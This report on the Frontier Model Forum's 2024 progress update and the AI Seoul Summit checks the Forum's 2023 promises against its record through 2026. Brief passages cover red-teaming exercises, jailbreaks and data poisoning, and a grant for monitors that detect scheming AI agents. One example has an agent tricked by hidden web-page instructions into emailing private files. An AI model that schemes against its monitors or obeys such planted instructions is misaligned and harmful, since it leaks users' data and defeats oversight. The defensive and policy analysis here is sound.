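# The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 progress update and the AI Seoul Summit

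## The Forum and what it promised in 2023

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum, or FMF) is a non-profit industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In 2024 it published a progress update on its lines of work, its research fund and its part in the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies on 21 and 22 May 2024. The update is dated 29 August 2024 on the Forum's *Publications* page, though people often place it in May. The day before the summit opened, the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta had joined.

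The Forum's 2024 update can be judged against its earlier promises. It made the main ones in 2023, at its launch in July, in a second announcement in October and in a short year-end review.

### Founders, definition and membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023 with a joint text, published as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) and Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Five days earlier, the same four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks posed* reproduces the text of these commitments, which include a pledge to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The four companies acted on that pledge by founding the Forum.

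According to its *Our mission* page, the Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for non-profit business associations. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it.

At the launch, the founders defined a frontier model as a large machine-learning model that can handle many kinds of tasks and goes beyond "the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, this covers only the next generation of models, since no existing model can exceed the best existing ones. Yet the first condition of membership was that a company develop and deploy frontier models. The founders evidently meant companies at or near the front of the field, and the Forum later rewrote the definition to match. For membership purposes, a frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms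 every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

In 2023, a company also had to show "strong commitment to frontier model safety", through technical and institutional means, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint projects. The founders did not say what would count as strong commitment. The current criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page are more demanding as written. A member must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, give evidence of safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

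### The July promises

The founders gave the Forum four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with people outside the companies, and AI applications for large social problems. They then turned the first three into areas of work for "the coming year" and added some promises about how they would set the Forum up. With the overlaps removed, the July text comes to eight promises:

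1. Identify best practices for frontier models, with a focus on safety standards, and promote them among industry, governments, civil society and academia. (Within the coming year.)
2. Identify the most important open questions in AI safety and coordinate research on them. (Within the coming year.)
3. Develop and share a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks, that is, tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. (Within the coming year, as the initial focus of the research work.)
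4. Establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information about AI safety and risks among companies, governments and others. (Within the coming year.)
5. Support the development of AI applications for problems such as climate change, the early detection and prevention of cancer, and cyber threats. (No date.)
6. Establish an advisory board, with a diversity of backgrounds, to help guide strategy and priorities. (Over the coming months.)
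7. Establish a charter, governance and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead the work. (No separate date.)
8. Consult civil society and governments on the design of the Forum and on ways to collaborate. (In the coming weeks.)

The founders listed six fields for the research in their second promise: adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands deliberate attack), mechanistic interpretability (working out which internal computations produce a model's outputs), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check), emergent behaviours, anomaly detection and access to models for independent researchers. The companies themselves decide who gets that access.

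### What the October announcement added

On 25 October 2023 the companies named the Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had run the AI and emerging technology programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The same announcement, published as the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, contained three further promises:

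9. Launch the AI Safety Fund (AISF), with a first call for proposals "within the next few months" and grants shortly afterwards.
10. Continue the work on red teaming, the structured probing of AI systems for dangers and weaknesses, and publish other technical findings "as they become available".
11. Develop a responsible disclosure process through which AI developers can tell one another about vulnerabilities and potentially dangerous capabilities in frontier models, and about the remedies. (No date.)

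The fund was to pay independent researchers at universities, research institutions and start-ups, mainly to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, would administer it with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grant-making experience. The money, "over $10 million", came from the four companies and four philanthropic sources: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The companies did not say how much each had given. The total included a share that the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The companies also expected further donors.

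In cybersecurity, responsible disclosure means telling a program's maker about a flaw privately, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. The practice carries over imperfectly to dangerous AI capabilities. If one company's model can help with a weapon, rival models of similar strength may be able to as well, so competitors also need the warning. According to the announcement, some member companies had already found capabilities relevant to national security, and the founders proposed to use that work as a test case.

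The Forum's first paper came out with the announcement and was its only technical publication of the year. In the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, the members defined red teaming for AI as a structured process for probing systems and products to find "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The definition takes in data and infrastructure as well as the text a model produces. Each founder then described an exercise of its own:

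- Microsoft first had more than 20 in-house specialists examine the raw GPT-4 model. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft built on it, in weekly rounds. They found new risks at the second stage, and Microsoft concluded that developers need to test both the model and the product.
- OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to law, and gave them early versions of GPT-4.
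- Google DeepMind automated the work. One language model wrote test questions, a second model (Gopher) answered them, and a scoring program picked out the harmful answers. The method yielded about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies.
- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. It came to think that future models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology, possibly within two to three years.

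These descriptions are useful, but they do not set a standard. The exercises differ in who does the attacking and what counts as a finding, and the Forum did not say which kind a developer should carry out, or how much of it. Anthropic called red teaming "more art than science" in its contribution. Microsoft's account omits the hostile replies that Bing Chat gave users after its release in February 2023, which might have shown readers what red teaming had missed.

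### The position at the end of the year

In December Meserole summed up the first months in the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023). The Forum was setting up workstreams, standing groups in which experts from the member companies develop shared practices on one subject. The call for proposals would come "early in 2024", and an announcement of the advisory board's members would follow in the new year. Meserole also made two promises that were new or newly definite:

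12. Publish white papers on AI safety topics, building on the red-teaming paper. (In 2024.)
13. Open the Forum to new members. (In 2024.)

Neither the review nor the October announcement mentions the public library of evaluations, although in July the founders had made it the first focus of their research work.

### Which promises could fail

None of the thirteen promises had a calendar deadline, but several had a rough one. The "coming weeks" for consultation ended in the autumn of 2023. The "coming year" for the first four promises ended on 26 July 2024, about a month before the progress update, so the update is a natural place to look for an account of them. The deadline for the advisory board kept moving. In July the founders promised the board "over the coming months", in October they used the same words, and by December it was planned for 2024.

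A deadline is of limited use when outsiders cannot tell whether it was met. Anyone can check whether a public library, an advisory board or a call for proposals exists. The charter is harder to check, because the founders promised to write one but did not promise to publish it. Secure information sharing is confidential by design, and consultation may leave no public record. Evidence on these three commitments has to come from the Forum itself.

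Some promises were too vague to break. The clearest case is the fifth, "supporting efforts" on climate change or cancer. The founders attached no project, budget or measure to it, and large technology companies do work of that sort anyway. The promise to coordinate research on open questions was nearly as vague, and a single further paper would satisfy the promise of more technical findings. The first promise is somewhat easier to test. Almost any publication could pass for a best practice, but a reader can at least check whether it contains instructions for developers.

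### Reception

Supporters saw the Forum as a way to turn general pledges into shared methods. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien thought that the Forum lent weight to the White House commitments. They noted that competition law might limit how far rival companies can cooperate, even on safety, but suggested that the White House's endorsement of information sharing could ease that worry. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the launch text as *Frontier Model Forum* on the day of the launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety. Part of the hope there was that the companies would first try out evaluations that governments could later require of every developer.

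Most of the press was more sceptical, and much of the doubt concerned regulation. CNN (2023) reported that the launch came just before an expected push for binding rules in the United States and the European Union. Critics told the Financial Times that the companies were trying to avoid stronger regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*. One critic, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wanted government to set the rules and thought that talk of machines taking over distracted from data theft and surveillance. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could penalise a member for breaking the Forum's rules.

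Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, asked whether the Forum was the first real AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, answered that any attempt to influence policy can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum with caution but still use it, because the companies know things about their systems that regulators cannot learn from outside. He thought policymakers were responsible for guarding against undue influence. The Forum now states that it does not lobby, which is a narrower claim than saying it has no influence on policy. Critics mainly worry that the Forum could make binding rules less likely, which could happen even if it kept all thirteen promises.

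In October, Gizmodo called the $10 million fund "paltry" and compared it with the billions that Microsoft had put into OpenAI and the $4 billion that Amazon had recently committed to Anthropic. Amazon's commitment alone was 400 times the size of the fund. The comparison gives some idea of the founders' priorities, but little idea of how much research the money could buy.

Many commentators noticed that Meta was missing. Earlier that July the company had made its Llama 2 model free to download, and Zakrzewski and Tiku's *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up* connected its absence with a dispute over such releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had no objection to Llama 2 itself but was "very concerned about where it's going". A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post thought the absence was a good sign because a body without Meta probably placed meaningful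 demands on its members. Another participant doubted that anyone had shut Meta out and hoped it would join. Ee and O'Brien worried more about the Forum's coverage, since Amazon and Inflection were also missing. None of these writers reported whether Meta had declined an invitation or never received one. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Kayla Wood, told Zakrzewski and Tiku that the announcement was only "an initial launch" and that other companies were welcome. Meta and Amazon joined ten months later.

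## What the Forum published around the Seoul summit in 2024

### The order of events

Between January and August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum put out seven items, by its own list:

- 8 February: The Forum joins the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that develops ways of measuring AI safety.
- 1 April: It announces the first round of grants from the AI Safety Fund.
- 2 May: It publishes an issue brief, its name for a short paper of recommendations, on measuring training compute.
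- 20 May: Amazon and Meta join.
- 31 July: It publishes two more briefs, on safety evaluations and on security.
- 29 August: It publishes the progress update.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page, as it stood in September 2024, dates the progress update to 29 August. The Forum cannot have written the update in May, because it referred there to an OECD meeting in June and to the evaluations brief, which it had "recently released". People probably place the update in May because the Forum mentioned Seoul in the opening lines, and because the update is easy to confuse with the Forum's actual news that month, which came out the day before the summit began.

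Some proposed rules for AI would apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Such rules need an agreed way of counting those operations. *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum's brief of 2 May, accepts two methods. A developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's design, or multiply the time its chips ran by their top speed.

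The two methods' results can differ a lot. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations a second. The chip method gives about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, the design method gives about 3.5 × 10^25. A rule with a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover the model under the chip method but not under the design method. The Forum called the design method more precise and often preferable, and suggested that companies could use the chip method for a first check.

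It also recommended leaving out operations that a developer repeats only to save memory, and those spent on versions it later discards. The argument for the first exclusion is good, since the repeated work adds nothing to the model's abilities. The argument for the second is weaker, because developers learn from failed experiments. Both exclusions lower the count. It also recommended counting operations at low numerical precision in full, which works against developers because these operations take fewer resources to run.

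### Amazon and Meta join

To join, Amazon and Meta had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into their development process, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This is looser than the 2023 condition that a member develop and deploy frontier models, because a company could now qualify while still working towards its first. The announcement does not include the evidence either company gave.

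David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, promised continued innovation and "the necessary safeguards to protect consumers". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the Forum would let Meta work with others to identify and share best practices. MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety* repeated critics' complaint that the Forum's goals lacked specifics, and neither statement supplied any. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, listed both companies as participants in the summit, along with representatives of 20 governments.

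Meta's arrival changed the Forum more than Amazon's did because Meta was a major developer of open-weight models. It published the weights of its Llama models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse and cut users off.

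By the end of 2023, the open and closed approaches to AI models had separate industry groups. Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group for open-source AI, that December. Fortune (2023) noted that its first members did not include Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which had mostly kept their models closed. Fortune also reported researchers' criticism that Llama 2 was less open than Meta claimed. Meta joined the Forum five months later, giving companies on both sides of the dispute a place to work on safety together.

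It is less clear whether Meta changed anything in return. The commenter who welcomed Meta's absence in 2023, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the launch text by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI, added that the whole initiative might have been for show if Meta had joined without changing its approach. Clegg's statement offers little reassurance. He spoke of a "safer and open AI ecosystem", but neither he nor the Frontier Model Forum mentioned open weights or any condition on Meta's future releases.

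The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) still lists both companies as members. Elon Musk's xAI, whose absence from the launch Harrison Dupré had noticed, was not on the Forum's membership page in June 2025.

### The two July briefs

The briefs of 31 July were the first in two planned series, and they contain most of the practical advice that the Forum published before the update. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the member companies. It has six recommendations for anyone testing whether a model is dangerous:

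1. Involve experts in the risk at every stage, from designing the test to interpreting the results.
2. Test the whole product as well as the model inside it.
3. Consider measuring marginal risk, the danger that a system adds to what people can already do.
4. Put each task to the model in several different wordings, because small changes can alter the answer.
5. Test both ordinary use and deliberate attack.
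6. Publish some of the test questions and keep the rest secret.

The choice between marginal and absolute risk can determine whether a model looks dangerous. The Forum's example is a request for instructions on making explosives, which a search engine might also answer. Suppose testers with a search engine answer 60 out of 100 such questions correctly, and testers with an AI system answer 68. The absolute score of 68 sounds alarming, but the marginal risk is measured by the 8 points the system added over the search engine.

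The Forum thought that absolute risk could be the better measure for bias. For example, a hiring system might mark down equally good applicants from one group by 10 points, where human recruiters mark them down by 12. Measured by marginal risk, the system is 2 points better than the recruiters, but it still treats those applicants unfairly.

Marginal risk also depends on what the evaluator compares the model with. If users of each new model score 8 points higher than users of the one before, a developer who compares it only with its predecessor will find a small increase every time, even though the score rises from 60 to 84 over three models. Comparing each model with web search would avoid this, at least while search results do not rely on AI. But the Forum wrote more broadly of risk "relative to other applications", which leaves room for comparison with other AI systems. It did not set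 a baseline, but asked for open discussion of the right one where scientists disagree about a risk.

The advice to test whole products repeats the lesson that Microsoft drew from Bing Chat in the red-teaming paper. The Forum reasoned that frontier AI systems typically do not expose the underlying model without safeguards. That described ChatGPT well, but not Llama, whose developer had joined the Forum ten weeks earlier. People who download a model's weights can use it without the safeguards in the developer's product, so tests of that product may reveal little about what they can do with the model.

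The Forum saw reasons for and against publishing test questions. Outsiders can check and repeat a test more easily if they can see the questions and methods. But in fields such as biology the questions may be hazardous, a dishonest developer could train a model to pass the test, and published questions may end up in later models' training data. Showing only a sample is a sensible compromise. The same concerns would limit the public library of evaluations that the founders had promised in 2023, though the Forum did not mention the library in the brief.

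The security brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, is longer and more conventional. A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The Frontier Model Forum recommended giving staff and software only the access they need, and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. With both rules in place, a thief with one engineer's password could not carry out such a task alone. The Forum also recommended that companies encrypt the weights, log what insiders do, pay outside researchers who find flaws, and rehearse their response to a break-in. It suggested independent audits even where the law does not require them.

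Most of the practices on this list would also apply at a bank. The Forum acknowledged that it had drawn heavily on existing cybersecurity, and it left practices unique to AI for later briefs. It said the recommendations might not suit every company in every situation. It did not specify which attackers the measures should be able to stop, and a company that can keep out ordinary criminals may still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. It also did not report which practices each member already followed.

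### The August update

Four weeks later the Frontier Model Forum described the workstreams behind these briefs. Three of them deal with specific threats and two with general methods.

| Workstream | Done by 29 August 2024 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Set up a standing group of biosafety experts; began workshops with biosecurity experts from academia, industry and government | Best practices on threats, evaluations and safeguards |
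| Cyber | Began to convene a standing group of specialists in cyber threats and evaluations | Best practices on threats, evaluations and safeguards |
| Security of the models | Began to convene the members' cybersecurity experts; published a brief | Further practices and lessons, "where appropriate" |
| Safety evaluations | Held workshops and interviews with experts inside and outside the companies; published a brief | More briefs in the series |
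| Safety frameworks | Began work | A published account of what such frameworks have in common |

The cyber workstream covers attacks people could carry out with the help of AI, while the security workstream deals with protecting the models from theft and misuse. The Forum had brought experts together on biology and cyber but had not yet published anything on either.

The Forum's most urgent work was on safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for testing and limiting dangerous models. Every member had pledged in Seoul to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so the Forum was working out what a framework should contain while its members were due to write their own. It published a brief on the components of frameworks on 8 November 2024, one on AI for cyber defence on 22 November, and two on types of safety evaluation, one of them specific to biology,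 on 20 December.

Red teaming is not one of the workstreams, and the term does not appear in the update, although the founders had promised in October 2023 to continue that work. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* does list it among the methods that the fund would pay researchers to develop. The security brief recommends it in its older sense, a simulated cyberattack on a company's own systems. The evaluations brief advises testing against deliberate attack, which is largely the same practice, but does not use the term.

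In its December brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum treated red teaming as one of three main ways to evaluate a model. The other two were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and controlled studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. In red teaming, experts usually work with the model directly and adapt as they go, which makes it better suited to finding unexpected risks and weak safeguards. This role is reasonable, but Anthropic had hoped for more in the Forum's 2023 paper, where it wanted to standardise red teaming so that people could compare models fairly. None of the 2024 briefs on evaluation or security sets out a standard procedure.

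The Forum was less clear about the AI Safety Fund. It counted the first round as complete near the top of the update, but wrote further down that the fund had "recently solicited" proposals. It named no recipients. It expected to say more about another call for proposals in the autumn. It did not mention the advisory board or the public library of evaluations.

The Forum's other plans for the autumn and early 2025 were broad. It planned to publish more briefs, hold more workshops, and support the Paris summit and the network of government safety institutes announced in Seoul.

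### Outreach and lobbying

In 2023 the Forum's founders had promised secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. Under the heading of information-sharing, the update instead described telling citizens and policymakers what the Forum was learning. "Our goal is to inform and educate, not to lobby," the Forum wrote. Its later submissions to the US government would make that distinction somewhat harder to maintain.

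Its examples were mostly memberships and meetings. The Forum had taken part in the British and Korean summits, and in February it had become a founding member of the US consortium. In the Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, Meserole looked forward to working with government and civil society there. The consortium had more than 200 members, according to NIST (2024), the American standards agency that ran it, so founding membership was not rare.

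The Forum also cited a hearing of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president. The agenda from NAIAC (2024) lists Meserole on the opening panel on 5 March, alongside academic researchers, the journalist Julia Angwin and Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director. The panel's subject was what "safety" should mean in AI. NAIAC's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024) later cited Meserole's statement and those of nine other speakers. Meserole was one voice among many and the session was public, so giving this evidence was not lobbying in the ordinary sense. But an agency's definition of safety, whether narrow or broad, also determines which harms companies will have to test for.

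## Which of the 2023 promises were kept

By the autumn of 2026, the Forum had kept six of its thirteen promises (one of them late), partly kept three, and not kept another three. There is too little public evidence to judge whether it kept the remaining promise, which was to consult outsiders on its design.

| Promise | August 2024 update | Since then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best practices | Workstreams and two July briefs | 14 more briefs and 5 technical reports | Kept |
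| 2. Research on open questions | Support for the Safety Fund | Two rounds of grants and a laboratory study, but no published list of questions | Partly kept |
| 3. Public library of evaluations | No mention | No library; some benchmarks for specialists | Not kept |
| 4. Secure information sharing, including with governments | Outreach to the public | Agreement among member companies, March 2025 | Partly kept, late |
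| 5. Applications for social problems | No mention | No longer among the Forum's aims | Dropped |
| 6. Advisory board | No mention | No longer on the governance page | Dropped |
| 7. Charter, governance and funding | No mention | Board of company employees; income from fees | Kept, as far as outsiders can tell |
| 8. Consultation on the Forum's design | Meetings on other subjects | Nothing among its publications | Unclear |
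| 9. AI Safety Fund | A first round, without names | 23 grants worth about $9.2 million | Kept late |
| 10. Red teaming and technical findings | Briefs, but no mention of red teaming | Many papers, none mainly about red teaming; one grant for it | Partly kept |
| 11. Responsible disclosure between developers | No mention | Part of the March 2025 agreement | Kept |
| 12. White papers in 2024 | Recent briefs | Seven briefs by the end of the year | Kept |
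| 13. New members in 2024 | Already done in May | No further members by June 2026 | Kept |

### The AI Safety Fund

The fund was late from the start. Meserole had expected a call for proposals early in 2024, but the first round had no open call. In a notice of 1 April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum said the money would go to "solicited grantees", researchers whom the fund had approached itself. The fund planned to announce their names in July.

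The August update called the round complete but described its proposals as "recently solicited". That wording may reflect the invitation-only format, since the fund would have asked chosen researchers to apply. The format does not explain the timing, because the fund was supposedly already awarding the grants in April. The next news of the grants on the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page dates from November 2024, four months after the fund had meant to name the recipients.

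Open calls followed late that year on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The fund received more than 100 proposals and chose 11. Applicants waited about a year for the results, which the Frontier Model Forum published on 11 December 2025 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, received funding to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to their internal workings. Morgan State University is comparing how well people handle cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

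The first round paid $4 million to 12 recipients and the second paid over $5.2 million to 11, for a total of about $9.2 million. Yet the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives the amount allocated as "more than $10m" and calls the fund a "$12 million initiative". The larger figure is probably everything the fund has raised, since OpenAI described the original $10 million in 2023 as "initial funding". If so, about $2.8 million remained after the two rounds, minus the cost of running the fund. The Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent research bottlenecks.

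The claim that more than $10 million was allocated is harder to match with the grants, which total roughly $0.8 million less. Administrative costs might account for the gap, or the Forum may have counted grants it made directly, outside the fund. It has not published a breakdown.

The Forum also took control of the fund after the Meridian Institute, the outside administrator, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The founders had presented outside administration as a feature of the fund, with good reason, because much of the research tests the products of the companies that pay for it. The second round's awards came five months after the takeover. The Forum described the selection as a "rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers. It may have used the expert committee promised in 2023, but the announcement does not mention one.

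The money did produce useful work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used its grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. A person trying to grow a virus has to work out why experiments fail, as well as know the facts in textbooks. The test measures how well a model can help with those failures, and its questions use original photographs and microscope images as well as text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) offers the questions to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, but gives no scores for any model.

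A high score would not show whether a beginner could use the advice in a laboratory. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, paid for a separate study to test this. The study splits novices into two groups and has both attempt the same laboratory procedure, at a moderate biosafety level. One group has a leading AI model and the other has only the internet, so the difference in their success rates measures what the model adds. This is the marginal-risk comparison from the Forum's July 2024 brief, with web search as the baseline. Outside experts in biosafety and national security review the results, and their review determines whether and when the results are published.

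### Sharing information about dangers

The August 2024 update dealt mainly with informing the public, but the Forum was already working on an information-sharing agreement, which was closer to what it had promised. It spent about a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, then published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* in March 2025. All six members signed, eight months after the end of the "coming year" that the founders had given themselves.

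The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can tell one another who the attackers may be and how they work.
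- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The last category is the most demanding for a company, because a warning about a new capability may also reveal to competitors how strong its next model is. The announcement does not oblige members to give such warnings. Even so, the agreement provides the channel between developers that the founders had promised, which they called responsible disclosure. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other members about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

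Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses, and to build datasets for testing models' answers. The Forum didn't say how many warnings members had sent, or describe any case where a warning led a company to fix something. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but a yearly count of warnings would reveal little to attackers.

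The first use of the Forum's information sharing to make the news concerned competition from China. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. It becomes adversarial when the student's developer does it on a large scale and against the teacher's terms of service.

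There is a safety argument for stopping this. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional committee in June that the student model picks up abilities without the safeguards. If its developer then releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. The companies also have a commercial reason. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), by the Washington national security think tank FDD, points out that Chinese models are often cheaper or free. It adds that competition law could get in the way. American authorities said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Records of how customers use a model might fall under that exception.

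Governments are not part of the agreement, although the founders had promised mechanisms that included them. The Frontier Model Forum restricted sharing to its members in 2025. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies first, then build further channels to governments and others "as needed". Its *FMF Information Sharing* page still describes a mandate that covers industry, civil society and government.

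Meserole answered that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He advised policymakers to strengthen these instead of creating new ones. That may well be quicker, particularly as the government's planned centre for sharing information about AI threats had no timetable in February 2026, according to FDD. But it leaves each company to decide what to tell the government, and a member that warns the other five does not have to tell any official.

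The Forum also wants to keep information sharing separate from legal duties to report incidents. In its slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum advises against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger such duties. Companies would probably share less if every warning could start a legal process. This separation also means that the Forum's channel cannot replace reporting to a regulator.

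### Best practices and red teaming

The Forum has done most on best practices. Its biology workstream had produced no papers by August 2024 but became the most productive of the workstreams on particular threats. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to make public, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. A May 2025 brief describes a threshold, on which the industry was starting to agree, for when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Later briefs cover preventing misuse (July 2025), testing in several languages (July 2026) and AI agents that use biological software (July 2026).

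On cybersecurity, the Forum followed its November 2024 brief on defence with a technical report on advanced cyber risks in February 2026 and a brief on securing AI agents that June. The agents brief divides an agent into four layers: the model, the software built around it, the computing environment it runs in, and the outside tools it can use. The model and its software can fail in ways that are hard to predict, but developers can limit the damage through firmer controls on the environment and tools.

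Meserole gave Congress an example of such a limit. An agent is especially risky if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's files opens a web page with hidden instructions to email those files to a stranger. If the assistant cannot send anything, the attack fails. Meserole suggested that no single agent should have all three abilities in higher-risk uses, and acknowledged that this makes agents less useful.

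This kind of advice is specific enough for a developer to follow, so the Forum kept the first promise in substance. But the Forum is cautious about how much authority the advice carries. Half of the 14 briefs since the August update have "preliminary" or "emerging" in their titles.

The Frontier Model Forum made less progress on red teaming. The October 2023 paper remains the only one about red teaming on its list of publications. The fund has supported some work in this area, including a project by the company Faculty AI to automate red teaming for biological risks. The Forum still has not published the common standard that Anthropic wanted.

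### The library, the applications and the advisory board

The public library of evaluations does not seem to exist, as it is not among the Forum's publications. The closest equivalents have limited access. SecureBio's virology test is for specialists. A second benchmark, about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats from the firm Nemesys Insights, was awaiting a hazard review when the Forum described it in 2025. The datasets that members built under the sharing agreement are also private, though the Forum hoped to say more about them during 2026.

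Some of these questions are too hazardous to publish, but the founders had promised technical evaluations and benchmarks in general, and many tests are safe to publish. The Forum could also have published a catalogue of the hazardous tests that described their methods and limits but left out the questions.

The Frontier Model Forum dropped its fourth objective, applications for problems such as cancer and climate change, early. By September 2024 its mission page listed only research, best practices and information sharing. In August 2026 its homepage again had four "core objectives", but none concerned applications. The homepage kept only a general hope that safe models will "meet society's most pressing needs". This is the least serious of the broken promises, since a small safety body had little to add to such work.

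The loss of the advisory board matters more. In September 2024 the Forum still said that a "global advisory board" with members from academia and civil society would inform its work. The Forum's current governance page omits that sentence without explanation. The fund's advisory committee was a separate group with a narrower job, and so are the experts who review the laboratory study.

The annual report names six members of the operating board, which oversees the Forum. There is one from each company, and there are no outsiders. Four of the six have titles in policy or public affairs. The Forum does consult outside experts, for instance in its biology group, which met every two months.

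### Money, lobbying and self-regulation

The Forum is small, with revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Programmes accounted for 55 per cent of spending in one of those years and 61 per cent in the other.

The Frontier Model Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying", although American law allows a non-profit of its type to do so. There do not appear to be any lobbying filings in its name. It has, however, sent the US government five public comments, the first eleven days after its August 2024 update distinguished informing from lobbying. Four concern technical guidance, such as how to test AI agents or models used in chemistry and biology. The other, from March 2025, addressed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a much broader policy document.

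Under American law, written answers to a public request for comment and testimony to Congress do not count as lobbying, so the Forum's statement seems to be legally accurate. It is too strong if lobbying is understood in the ordinary sense. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate "specific policy measures", but in the same testimony he advised against new channels for sharing information, asked for clearer guidance on competition law and export controls, and said that efforts to protect infrastructure are ineffective without action on distillation. These requests may be good ideas, but they would also benefit the Forum's members.

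The members do far more lobbying themselves. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's total for the year had passed $3.5 million by the end of June. That is more than the Forum took in during its entire 2025 financial year.

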